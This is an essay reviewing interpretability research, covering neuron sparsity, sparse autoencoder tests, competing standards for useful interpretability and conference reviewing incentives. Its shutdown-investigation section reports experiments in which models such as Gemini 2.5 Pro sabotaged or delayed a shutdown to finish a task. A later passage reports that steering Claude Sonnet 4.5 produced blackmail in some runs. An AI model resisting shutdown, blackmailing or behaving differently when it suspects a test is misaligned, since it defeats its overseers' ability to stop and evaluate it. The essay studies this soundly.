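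Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. These figures are preliminary and depend on which activations are considered weak enough to ignore and on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron detected "iy" early in training, then "diy", and then "do it yourself", and whether that is one concept or three is partly a matter of taste.

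A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer numbers. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied to zero on each pass through another Qwen model, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. By the same rough scaling rule as before, this is like losing a little under half of the training compute, much less than Bushnaq's estimate for an SAE at a single layer. A language model given a short description of a neuron could also distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

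Those sparsity figures came from a single model. Within weeks, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep to limit the damage to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose about twentyfold. The number matters more to a person who has to read through the active neurons, because it means there is more to read in a larger model. The result doesn't refute Cammarata's claim that each neuron is readable.

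Other researchers have reached conclusions similar to Cammarata's. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that describing a model's computation with neurons takes no more active parts than describing it with SAE features. Arora and Wu had also led the work on AxBench. In November, Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap (2026), of Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output, where earlier work had mostly looked at what makes it fire. For example, one neuron fires on two questions that look unrelated, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it promotes the word "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper. Their paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reports that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about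 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

The researchers also ran practical tests straight away. Neurons usually detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which had also beaten SAEs at detection. For steering, neurons did about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models. Neurons are already part of the model, so using them avoids the large amount of compute needed to train a good SAE.

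### Would earlier tests have saved effort?

The DeepMind team thinks it made serious tactical errors in 2024. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it says it would have progressed much faster by using proxy tasks instead of reconstruction and sparsity. Proxy tasks can be measured today and stand in for a later goal. The team is probably right about the work on reconstruction error. The test for harmful requests needed only a few thousand prompts, an SAE and a linear probe. The team could have run a version of it on an early SAE, and a similar result would have been a good reason to stop competing over small reductions in reconstruction error.

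It is less clear that such a result would have persuaded anyone. Supporters could have blamed the immaturity of the early SAEs, and Smith and colleagues admit that it is extremely hard to tell whether a flaw is fundamental or whether later work will fix it. Some tests also could not be run until the necessary tools were available. AxBench relied on SAEs that DeepMind had trained and released, and on a public list of labels for their features.

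Early tests would not necessarily have prevented the discoveries either. Smith and colleagues found the question-mark feature while running a practical test, and they kept SAEs as a tool after the test went badly. Someone who wants to find unexpected things in a model needs a working SAE, but probably not the one with the lowest possible error. The danger is that a funder might have concluded from failure at detection that SAEs were not useful for anything. In 2023 there would have been little evidence against that conclusion, because a fair test of discovery needs something like a model with a deliberately hidden goal, and researchers have only recently learned to make good ones.

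Of all the baselines, neurons might have changed the field's direction most. An early comparison with SAEs, in a 2023 Anthropic study of a small model, gave the median neuron 0 out of 14 for interpretability. That comparison relied on what made each neuron fire. Neurons might have done better on a practical test of detection or steering, as they did in 2026. But in 2026, Tigges and colleagues and Shone and Dunlap had AI agents to help them describe and choose among huge numbers of neurons, and nobody had agents that good in 2023.

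## Standards proposed for useful interpretability

The tests of sparse autoencoders showed that reconstruction error was a poor guide to usefulness, but they didn't settle what to measure instead. Between December 2025 and May 2026, interpretability researchers proposed three standards. Leo Gao wanted to measure understanding directly, Google DeepMind's team wanted to use tasks that stand in for a safety goal, and Orgad and colleagues wanted to ask what decisions a finding makes possible. The three are easiest to compare on a single result, an explanation of how a small network counts brackets.

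### A network that counts brackets

In an ordinary language model, each neuron connects to many others, which makes a computation hard to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers on Python code. After every training step, they removed most of the connections by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

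They then looked for the circuit behind each of 20 simple tasks, in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. They removed as many parts as they could while holding the loss at 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. To remove a part, they froze it at its average activation over the training text. The resulting circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

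In one task, the model has to close a flat list with one bracket or a nested list with two. It works roughly like this:

1. The model marks every opening bracket.
2. An attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, averages these marks over everything so far. The average serves as an estimate of how deeply the list is nested.
3. A second head compares the estimate with a threshold. If the estimate is high enough, the model writes two brackets.

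This is a poor way to count, because an average depends on the length of the text. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, while two among 50 give 0.04. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close a long nested list with only one bracket. It did, even when they put back every part they had removed. Unmatched brackets in a comment caused the opposite error, making the model close a flat list with two. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so the weakness wasn't limited to sparse networks.

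### Measuring the understanding itself

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao suggests replacing part of a model with its explanation and checking that the model still performs as well. To test the explanation of a feature, researchers predict from the explanation alone when the feature will be active, then feed those predictions into the model in place of the real activations.

The counterpart for circuits is causal scrubbing, in which researchers swap in activations from other inputs that should be equivalent under the explanation. Suppose the explanation is that only the share of opening brackets matters to the bracket-counting model. Replacing the model's estimate of nesting depth with its estimate for an unrelated list that has the same share should then leave its answer unchanged. If the answer changes, the explanation is missing something.

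Most researchers use a weaker test of faithfulness. Arora and colleagues define it, for a circuit C in a model M, as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m(M) is the whole model's score on the task, m(C) is the score with everything outside the circuit frozen at its average, and m(∅) is the score with everything frozen. A perfect circuit gets 1. Researchers can also freeze the circuit and keep the rest, in which case the ideal result is 0.

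Gao measures progress against a well-known circuit. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found 26 attention heads that together detect which name has appeared twice, turn the model's attention away from it and copy the other name. On its own, this circuit kept 87% of the gap between the model's scores for "Mary" and "John".

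That score did not measure whether the circuit would still behave like the whole model after both lost the same heads. This mattered because when Wang and colleagues removed the main heads that copy the name, other heads took over and the preference fell by only 5%. They therefore added a stricter test, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and the whole model and compared the two. The two still behaved alike when the heads were chosen at random, but a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal opened a gap as large as 87% of the original preference (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence).

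The 26 heads have 64 channels each, or 1,664 in total, and Wang and colleagues didn't try to explain the layers between them. Gao and colleagues report explaining behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Their test is also somewhat harder. Wang and colleagues froze the rest of the model at its average activations over similar sentences with different names, so the frozen parts could still indicate that a name should come next. Gao and colleagues averaged over all the training text, which removes most of that information.

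The comparison favors the newer work because Gao and colleagues built their models to be easy to explain. Gao guesses that the techniques can be extended to existing models. In a first attempt, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. They changed the sparse model's representation of whether a string had opened with a single or a double quotation mark, then used a bridge to apply the change to the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. The same procedure had a smaller effect on a second task.

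Gao also says that every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strictest measures researchers can devise. Gao and colleagues accept that they would need some form of causal scrubbing to be fully confident in their own circuits. Gao sees the zeros as evidence of how much room there is for progress, which would mean passing harder and harder tests. But a result on a harder test may look no better than an older result, so Gao wants the field to give more credit for rigour.

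A measure that scores every method zero can't help researchers choose between methods today. In practice, researchers apply this standard as a series of weaker tests, and they have some freedom to pick the one their circuit passes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

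The bracket circuit does well by comparison. It is small, it passes the weaker test, and it helped the researchers find mistakes the model makes on types of input they hadn't used to find the circuit. But they chose it for detailed study partly because it looked simple, and they left out some apparently redundant parts by hand. Gao also says that neurons and connections picked at random from these models are much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) has since made some progress on this, finding that a substantial share of the surviving weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

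### From a safety goal to a task

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with the outcome a researcher wants and working back to something measurable. The DeepMind team calls the intermediate goal a North Star and the measurable stand-in a proxy task. Its examples include these:

| Final goal | Intermediate goal | Task on current models |
|---|---|---|
| Catch a model that is scheming | Identify hidden goals in powerful future systems | Give a model a known goal and have people who don't know it try to find it |
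| Evaluate how well future models behave | Stop models acting differently when tested | Suppress this behaviour in a model that shows it now |
| Control what models learn from fine-tuning | Stop them learning a misleading cue that nobody can remove from the data | Put the cue in every example, then prevent the model from learning it without changing the data |

A proxy task is good if success would make the researcher believe they had made progress towards the intermediate goal. The team found that lower reconstruction error in sparse autoencoders does not meet this standard.

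The task can be an engineering benchmark, but if a project is meant to explain something, the team also accepts a prediction that follows from the explanation and could turn out to be false. For example, if a model's refusals depend on a single direction in its activations, removing that direction should make it comply with harmful requests. The team prefers predictions about what a model will do over claims made entirely in interpretability terms, such as that a feature is "causally meaningful".

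The prediction about long lists meets this requirement. The team's examples of tests of understanding include inputs designed by hand to exploit an explanation. The team would be harder to satisfy about the intermediate goal, since counting brackets in a small Python model is far from any safety problem. The team expects more from projects on tiny models because researchers can easily spend months on quirks that don't occur in larger ones.

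### The shutdown investigation

The team's main example of a successful investigation began with a report by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism so that they can keep working. One possible explanation was a drive to survive. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes how the team tested this with a modified version of Palisade's set-up.

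Gemini 2.5 Pro had to run a command repeatedly to get maths problems and submit all its answers at the end. On the third call, it learned that the next call would shut it down. The researchers counted only an immediate further call as compliance, and ran each version 1,000 times:

| What the model was told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and you must allow it | 84% |
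| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace you | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown after the answers are in | 100% |

The first figure overstates the resistance, because many of the other responses were attempts to submit early or save the results. The researchers read the model's written reasoning in the runs where it had been warned but still didn't comply, and found that it repeatedly said it needed to finish its task or avoid losing its work. They concluded that the model couldn't tell which instruction took priority, and tested that explanation with the clearer prompt. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 of their runs with the same prompt.

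*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* uses this case, in which nobody had to examine the model's activations, to argue for trying simple methods first, such as reading a model's reasoning and changing its prompt. Developers can also act on the result by stating explicitly which instruction has priority.

With no failures in 1,000 independent runs, the true failure rate is probably below 0.3%, but only for that prompt in that environment. The result doesn't show that models have no preference for survival, and Google DeepMind says a mild one could remain. Gemini may also have suspected a test. In 89% of the runs where it was warned and didn't comply, it considered whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. It also finds that the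 clarity of the instruction matters, but reports that several models still sometimes subvert the mechanism to finish a task.

A commenter on the DeepMind post thought the investigation had addressed the wrong question. The commenter argued that staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so a model that blocks a shutdown to finish its work is already reasoning in the way that worries safety researchers. A clear instruction can outweigh this reasoning without removing it, and developers can't write an instruction for every situation. One of the investigators replied that the model could have been trying to finish this particular task, without any general tendency to preserve itself. The commenter answered that the worry had always been about reasoning from particular tasks, which a more capable model would apply more widely.

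Both sides accept the measurements. The investigation made real progress if the intermediate goal is to find out whether a model values survival for its own sake, but much less if the goal is to find out whether models will resist control that interferes with their work. People can therefore disagree about what success on a well-designed proxy task means, because they had different goals in mind.

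### What a finding lets people do

Orgad and colleagues call interpretability work actionable if its insights inform actions towards goals outside interpretability. They define an action as a decision that someone would not have made without the insight. The goals can include better-performing models as well as safer ones, so their standard is broader than the DeepMind team's.

Orgad and colleagues score actionability on two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers describe the action, and validation is how much evidence they have that it helps. In 2021 Geva and colleagues described certain Transformer layers as a memory that stores values under keys, but they recommended nothing specific, so their work is low on both dimensions. Meng and colleagues later used this idea to edit individual facts in a model and tested the edits, which puts their work high on both. King and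 colleagues' approach to verifying scientific models is concrete but so far untested. Orgad and colleagues give no example of work with low concreteness and high validation, which makes sense because it is hard to test an action nobody has specified.

Their checklist has six items. The bracket circuit does poorly on most of them:

| Checklist item | The bracket circuit |
|---|---|
| Define a problem the work should eventually solve | A distant one, understanding whole models |
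| Identify who will act on the result | Mainly other interpretability researchers |
| Propose concrete actions | Partly: train sparse models of narrow behaviours such as deception, to support arguments that a system is safe |
| Carry out the action and test it | No |
| Use realistic models and data | Real Python code, but small models and artificial tasks |
| Beat standard methods, generalise, avoid side effects and help the intended audience | No comparison with standard methods, though the failure on long lists did generalise |

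The most demanding requirement, in the last item, is to compare interpretability methods with other approaches. Orgad and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers are "grading on a curve" when they compare their methods only with each other. They want to know, for example, whether using a sparse autoencoder to make a model refuse harmful requests works better than a carefully written prompt or a little fine-tuning.

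The bracket circuit would do poorly in a comparison like this. A developer could discover that a coding model miscounts brackets by testing it on long lists, and could probably fix the problem by training it on more of them. In 2022, Wang and colleagues used their circuit to design text that would confuse GPT-2. When they added a sentence that mentioned Mary a second time, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. But they admitted that someone could also have found these examples without the circuit, given enough effort.

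Some of the measures Orgad and colleagues propose overlap with Gao's, such as checking whether changing a component has the predicted effect and leaves other behaviour unchanged. But they add tests on people, which the other two standards largely lack. They recommend measuring whether explanations lead to better or faster decisions, because an explanation can describe a model correctly and still not help a doctor decide whether to trust a diagnosis.

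They say repeatedly that exploratory work remains valuable and that not every project has to lead to immediate action. Geva and colleagues' paper shows why, because it would have scored badly on the checklist in 2021 but later made useful methods possible. Actionability, like other tests of usefulness, is therefore better for judging a line of research than a single new paper, although presenting it as a checklist encourages people to apply it to single papers.

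### When success on the task stops meaning progress

A researcher who optimizes for any measurable target may meet it without reaching the goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of a lie detector that responds to explicit admissions in a model's reasoning, such as "I should lie now". The detector could get a perfect score on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that deceives more carefully.

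According to Joshi and colleagues, success on a proxy supports a stronger conclusion only if it rules out explanations under which a method would pass the proxy but fail at the real goal. Suppose a new detector is equally likely to pick up deception or something shallow. If 90% of real detectors and 80% of shallow ones would pass the test, passing raises the chance that this one is real from 50% to only 53%. If only 10% of shallow detectors would pass, the chance rises to 90%.

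Even the better test becomes weak if researchers use it to choose among many attempts. If they try 20 shallow detectors, each with an independent 10% chance of passing, there is an 88% chance that at least one passes.

The DeepMind team advises researchers to keep challenging their own results, test on different data and replace a task that no longer tracks the goal. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that supports the team's general approach, objects that the team never explains how anyone would notice that a task had stopped tracking the goal.

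One partial answer is to keep some measurements out of the optimisation. When Jack Lindsey's team steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from treating its situation as a test, several steering vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it resort to blackmail, while other vectors did lead to blackmail. Judged only by mentions of tests, all these vectors would have seemed equally good. They differed in the rate of misbehaviour, which was informative because nobody had been trying to raise it. If the researchers had selected vectors for producing misbehaviour, they might just have found ones that make a model behave badly.

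Researchers also disagree about which tasks are likely to stay good proxies. One commenter on the DeepMind post preferred models deliberately trained to have a problem expected in future systems. Researchers can sometimes extract a secret from a model by writing the first words of its answer, but this may work only because current models don't recognize the trick. The commenter suggested teaching a model about the trick and then testing the method again. One of the post's authors preferred problems that arise in real models, where they are available, and doubted that free exploration of an artificial one would teach general lessons. It would make sense to test a method on both kinds of model if people hope to use it on more capable ones.

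Gao's measures can drift in the same way. Gao and colleagues say circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability, and a small circuit could still be made of parts that nobody understands. Gao expects researchers to find flaws in the current measures and replace them.

### Young methods and established ones

Many people have spent years improving prompting and fine-tuning, so a new method that loses to them may only be immature, as early sparse autoencoders might have been. Sparse models are an extreme case, because they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability and would lose almost any comparison that took compute into account.

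This is a good reason not to use sparse models in products, but a weaker reason to stop studying them, because Gao and colleagues found that larger sparse models offered a better compromise between ability and interpretability. Whether this trend continues matters more to a researcher than the current gap. It hasn't continued very far yet, because Gao and colleagues have had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

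The DeepMind team handles the problem partly by separating two types of contribution. Researchers who claim to have a better method must compare it with simpler ones, but for those who claim to have explained something, this comparison matters less than making a surprising prediction that comes true. The team also suggests developing new methods for tasks on which the standard ones have already failed, so that a new method doesn't have to outperform a strong existing one.

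Yet the DeepMind team wants attempts at full reverse engineering to be tested on tasks too, like any other approach. Gao would judge them by whether they explain more of a model under stricter tests. The two therefore disagree about the bracket circuit. Gao sees it as a step towards explaining a whole small model, perhaps one as capable as GPT-1, and thinks that what people learned from doing so would help them explain the next model. The DeepMind team would want to see some of the benefit sooner.

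### Usefulness without understanding

Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, argues that the pragmatic approach combines the disadvantages of two other approaches. Researchers take on the extra work of using a model's internals, then must compete with methods that avoid this work. Over time, only the projects that improve a metric survive, whether or not anyone learns how the model works. Yogesh thinks researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the metric.

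Yogesh's example is the natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into written descriptions. Its developers warn that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a description, and that a description may include things the activation doesn't contain. The autoencoder might help an auditor find a problem, but Yogesh doesn't count that as understanding.

The distinction is correct, and the DeepMind team accepts it. It describes the main result of the Sonnet 4.5 work as an application achieved with a very incomplete understanding of the model. Joshi and colleagues, who had warned that changing a behaviour doesn't identify its mechanism, also checked 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers. They found that the wording of about half could suggest more than the evidence supported, although they think this is partly due to loose terminology.

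A practical test doesn't have to crowd out understanding. In the shutdown investigation, the rise to 100% compliance mattered mainly because an explanation had predicted it. Yogesh's worry applies more to projects whose only result is a better score. Researchers can guard against it by saying in advance what their explanation rules out. Gao and colleagues could do this for the bracket counter, because their account would have been wrong if the model had handled long lists without trouble.

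### Training an assistant to explain models

Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of the 2022 paper on Mary and John, proposed a combination of the two approaches in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*. He thinks pragmatic researchers are right to test their ideas on real behaviour, but that they pay too little attention to how a network builds complicated computations out of simpler ones. Ambitious researchers take this structure seriously, but he finds their route indirect and perhaps impossible. His alternative is to train AI assistants to do the interpretability:

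1. Choose a task that an assistant can do well only if it learns something important about another model's internals, such as predicting what will happen when someone changes an activation.
2. Train the assistant on a large amount of data from that model.
3. Design the assistant so that people can get at what it has learned.

Steinhardt and his colleagues built a system called a Predictive Concept Decoder. One part compresses a model's activations into a short list of active concepts. A second part receives only this list and uses it to predict the model's behaviour or answer a person's questions about the model, so the list shows what information an answer could have used. Steinhardt values sparse features because people can inspect them, and doesn't claim that they untangle superposition.

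The proposal gives researchers a score they can improve with more data and computing power. That is an advantage over Gao's approach, in which people work out each circuit by hand. But an assistant can predict a model very well without helping a person understand it. Two different lists of concepts might also lead to equally good predictions, and then the score wouldn't show which one describes the model correctly. Steinhardt suggests having assistants make claims that people can test, and rewarding the assistants for how well people do with their help.

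The bracket counter would be a good test of such an assistant, because researchers already know much about how it works. An assistant trained only on short lists could learn that nested lists usually end in two brackets and predict the model's output almost perfectly. If it had found the averaging step, it should also be able to warn that the model will fail on long lists.

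## What conferences, reviewers and citations reward

Researchers can adopt any of these standards, but they still have to get their papers accepted. Machine learning papers usually go to conferences, where a few reviewers judge each submission within about a month. Two groups have complained about what those reviewers reward, and they seem to want opposite changes.

Nakkiran and Belkin, who had each led a paper on double descent, argued in *Incentivizing Empirical Science in Machine Learning* (2022) that the main conferences give too little support to experiments that neither prove a theorem nor improve an application. They said reviewers often judge such work by whether it raises performance. Four years later, Orgad and colleagues complained that reviewers of interpretability papers care too little about practical use, and can accept a paper for its new method alone while dismissing a practical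 demonstration as "merely engineering".

### Why both complaints can be true

ICML (2026) lets reviewers bid for submissions that interest them and that they are qualified to judge, so interpretability papers probably go mostly to interpretability researchers, and papers on training methods to other reviewers. Orgad and colleagues say that anyone who proposes a new training method has to show gains on established benchmarks, whereas interpretability researchers haven't agreed on any. Reviewers of an interpretability paper therefore can't ask for a better score on a standard benchmark, as they could with a training method.

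The two complaints also involve different ideas of usefulness. The reviewers Nakkiran and Belkin worry about want a higher score, usually on a benchmark, which a method can achieve without anyone ever using it. Orgad and colleagues want research to help people outside interpretability make better decisions.

An emphasis on new methods would hurt both kinds of neglected work. Woods (2018), in *Expanding search in the space of empirical ML*, described applied machine learning as a search for good combinations of problem, data and algorithm. Woods, who worked at the security company Duo Security, thought conferences pushed researchers to explore mainly the algorithms. Someone who studies an existing network has no new algorithm to offer, and neither does an engineer who finds a fault in a product with an existing tool. Together, the complaints suggest something like this:

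| Submission | New method? | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| A new layer that raises a benchmark score | Yes | None of this kind |
| A new way to find circuits, with no application | Yes | Few from interpretability reviewers |
| A careful study of when grokking occurs | No | It proves no theorem and improves no score |
| An existing probe used to find a fault in a product | No | It is merely engineering |

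Neither group has strong evidence about reviewers' behaviour. Nakkiran and Belkin call the problem "folklore", and their evidence for it is mainly gaps in the conferences' rules. In the latest calls for papers, none of the three main conferences had a subject area for experimental science without theorems or asked for work on understanding existing systems, and none told reviewers how to judge such work. They also cite the many workshops on the subject as a sign that it lacks an established venue, although the workshops could equally mean that it is thriving.

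Some experimental science has done very well at conferences. ICLR gave the lottery ticket paper a best paper award in 2019. In 2024 the three conferences accepted 389 papers that mention double descent, grokking or lottery tickets, by Jeffares and van der Schaar's count. The count doesn't show how many similar papers reviewers rejected, but it is hard to reconcile with Nakkiran and Belkin's claim that the system effectively suppresses this kind of research.

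The only reviewing figure that Orgad and colleagues give comes from a 2025 ICML workshop on actionable interpretability. In 21.8% of the submissions, at least one reviewer said the work wasn't actionable enough. If each paper had three reviewers who judged independently, a complaint in about 8% of reviews would produce that figure. The workshop's reviewers were also looking for actionability, so the figure is weak evidence of how reviewers judge papers at the main conferences.

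### What influential papers claim to value

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, studied the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and labelled more than 3,500 sentences with the qualities that the writers presented as desirable. The most common were:

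| Value | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalisation | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |

Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that the field already has practical aims, citing the first two figures and the finding that over half of the papers valued real-world application. But the labels are broader than this suggests. One sentence labelled "performance" describes a proof about how unlabelled data can make classifiers more robust. Another suggests examining why a combination of assumptions works so well, which is close to the curiosity that Nakkiran and Belkin want to encourage. So the 96% includes papers that weren't mainly aimed at a better score.

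Other results from the same study count against Jeffares and van der Schaar's reading. Birhane and colleagues found that 68% of the papers mentioned no societal need, and only 4% rigorously explained how the project would serve one. Papers that mentioned real-world applications usually did so in the introduction and rarely returned to them. Most papers justified their projects by the needs of other machine learning researchers, including the need to understand something. These papers may still be useful, since a faster training method can help engineers without serving any stated societal need. But the results suggest that researchers often bring up practical applications when they introduce their work and give them less attention when they do it.

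The study can't show which of these values made the papers successful, because it had no comparison group. Papers that nobody cited may praise performance just as often. The labelling also took judgement. Pairs of readers agreed 87% of the time on which values a paper expressed, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance.

In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) analysed a larger and more recent sample of 226,600 abstracts published between 2013 and 2022. They labelled 1,032 sentences by hand and used lists of words to find ten values in the rest. Abstracts in AI-related fields such as computer vision stressed performance, generalisability and novelty. Over the decade, seven of the ten values became more common in AI-related fields as a whole, so researchers may simply have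 become more explicit about why their work is good.

Birhane and colleagues had warned that keyword methods favour values that are easy to spot. The word "novel" is easy to search for, but researchers can argue that a result explains something without using a standard phrase. Jiang and colleagues' figures are therefore more reliable for tracking one value over time than for comparing how much researchers care about novelty and understanding.

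### What people take from interpretability papers

Citations come closer to measuring what other researchers use. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) built a network of 185,384 papers around two leading language processing conferences, ACL and EMNLP, to study how much interpretability and analysis research had influenced the rest of the field. They defined this research broadly as any work that aims to better understand how language systems behave or work internally.

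Mosbach and colleagues compared random pairs of papers because a few famous papers can dominate an average. A random interpretability or analysis paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of having been cited more than a random machine translation paper from that year, where 50% would mean no difference. Interpretability and analysis papers received more citations from outside their subfield than from inside it. The researchers had to use a classifier to assign most papers to a subfield, and in two checks it identified interpretability and analysis correctly in 78% and 88% of cases.

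Other researchers cited the influential papers most often as background, less often for their methods and least often to compare results. Orgad and colleagues summarise this study as showing that the impact of interpretability is mostly conceptual, and that few citations credit it for changes to training, architecture or evaluation. The original study is more favourable than this summary, although Marius Mosbach and Mor Geva worked on both papers. The study examined 456 papers from outside the subfield that an automatic measure identified as strongly influenced by one of the ten most cited interpretability and analysis papers. Over 33% of those 456 papers proposed new methods.

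This is a good answer to the claim that such research never leads to better methods. It is a weaker answer to critics of mechanistic interpretability, because the broad definition includes datasets for measuring stereotypes, which researchers used to develop ways of reducing bias. Mosbach and colleagues also found that interpretability and analysis had strongly influenced 22 of the 50 most cited papers outside the subfield, fewer than half.

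They also surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom didn't work on interpretability or analysis. These were the most common effects on their own work:

| Effect | People in the subfield | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| It gives them research ideas | 91% | 60% |
| It changes how they think about what models can do | 77% | 65% |
| It helps them explain their own results | 64% | 59% |

In a survey by Mosbach and colleagues, only nine people said interpretability and analysis research didn't affect their work. Most thought progress over the previous five years would have been slower without it, but still possible. They thought it mattered most for research on bias and reasoning and least for the engineering of large language models, where 31% called it unimportant. People outside the subfield rated its contribution to progress more highly than those in it did. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that insiders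 may know the work better, or that outsiders may read only the best of it.

The survey is much better evidence about researchers than about industry. PhD students made up 41% of the sample, and only one respondent was an industry practitioner who didn't do research. Still, an idea that changes another researcher's project has downstream value, even if it never reaches a product. Many respondents disliked being asked about impact at all, including one who wrote, "It's cool! That's enough for me."

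### The rules in 2026

The main conferences have since responded to some of the complaints. NeurIPS (2026) introduced five contribution types in April, and authors must choose one when they submit. Most papers are expected to fall under "General". The others are "Theory", "Use-Inspired", "Concept & Feasibility" (for bold ideas too large to test fully in one paper) and "Negative Results".

Under the NeurIPS 2026 reviewing guidelines, reviewers fill in the same form for every type but apply the criteria differently. The other venues divide the judgement in their own ways:

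| Venue | What reviewers assess | Where usefulness comes in |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Quality, clarity, significance, originality | Part of significance, along with better understanding |
| ICML | Soundness, presentation, significance, originality | Part of significance, and again in the overall score |
| ICLR | The question, its motivation, support for the claims, significance | Part of significance, but new knowledge can be enough |
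| TMLR | Support for the claims, interest to some readers | Not required |

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) is a journal founded in 2022. Its reviewers judge whether a paper's evidence supports its claims and whether some of the journal's readers would want to know the findings. They don't have to predict the paper's impact.

ICML reviewers must judge soundness separately from impact, but their overall recommendation combines the two. A score of 5 out of 6 requires, among other things, "high impact on at least one sub-area of AI", or somewhat less impact on several. Reviewers have to predict this impact, which they do only moderately well. The impact can stay within one sub-area, so a paper on grokking could earn a high score because other grokking researchers are likely to build on it, even if nobody else does. ICML therefore rewards influence in general, and only part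 of that influence is downstream value.

ICLR tells reviewers that a paper can be significant without state-of-the-art results. NeurIPS and ICML tell reviewers that new insight into existing methods can be as valuable as a new method. NeurIPS also encourages in-depth analysis of how existing methods behave in its *Call For Papers 2026*. These written policies improve on what Nakkiran and Belkin described in 2022, though practice may differ.

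NeurIPS still has no separate type for experimental science, so it goes under "General". Reviewers may not penalise a theoretical paper for having no experiments, and its algorithms needn't beat the best existing ones. No equally direct rule protects an experimental paper that has no theory, although the general criteria accept experiments as support for a claim. Nakkiran and Belkin had complained that reviewers often asked for "theoretical justification" when the experiments were already a contribution.

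The "Use-Inspired" type at NeurIPS addresses the complaint about "merely engineering". The problem must come from people outside the NeurIPS community who already need a solution, and a new combination of existing methods can count as original. But a successful application isn't enough, because authors must also explain why their choices work or fail. In Stokes's terms, this is closer to use-inspired basic research, which he associated with Pasteur, than to the purely applied research he associated with Edison.

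Negative results must meet a stricter standard. They must contradict a popular belief, include a deeper analysis and change how people approach an important question. A negative result about something few people would need or want doesn't qualify. The finding that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests would have been a strong candidate. A refutation of one narrow explanation of grokking probably wouldn't be, even though refuting weak explanations is part of the scientific work that Jeffares and van der Schaar want to encourage.

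ICML reviews position papers separately, and reviewers may not comment on whether they agree. They score each paper on its significance, clarity, use of related work, support for its position and potential to start a useful discussion. The title must state the position, and the paper must answer credible opposing views. Rules like these give authors a reason to choose a bold title and a cautious argument. This may partly explain why the title of Jeffares and van der Schaar's ICML position paper from a year earlier sounds so much stronger than their request that people think more about impact.

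### How an incentive reaches a paper

Suppose that a student submitted a careful study of grokking to ICML 2026, and that one reviewer wanted to know how it would improve the networks people actually train. The official timetable would have left the student with these choices:

1. The full paper was due on 28 January and the reviews on 12 March.
2. From 24 March, the student had two weeks to discuss the reviews, with at most 5,000 characters for each reply. That is enough time for a small extra experiment, but probably not for a serious test on a large model.
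3. ICML announced its decisions on 30 April. Abstracts for NeurIPS were due on 4 May.

A student whose paper was rejected had four days to prepare an abstract for the next conference. In that time it is easy to add a claim that the results could improve training, but very hard to find out whether they do. The claim might satisfy the next reviewer, who has no quick way to check it.

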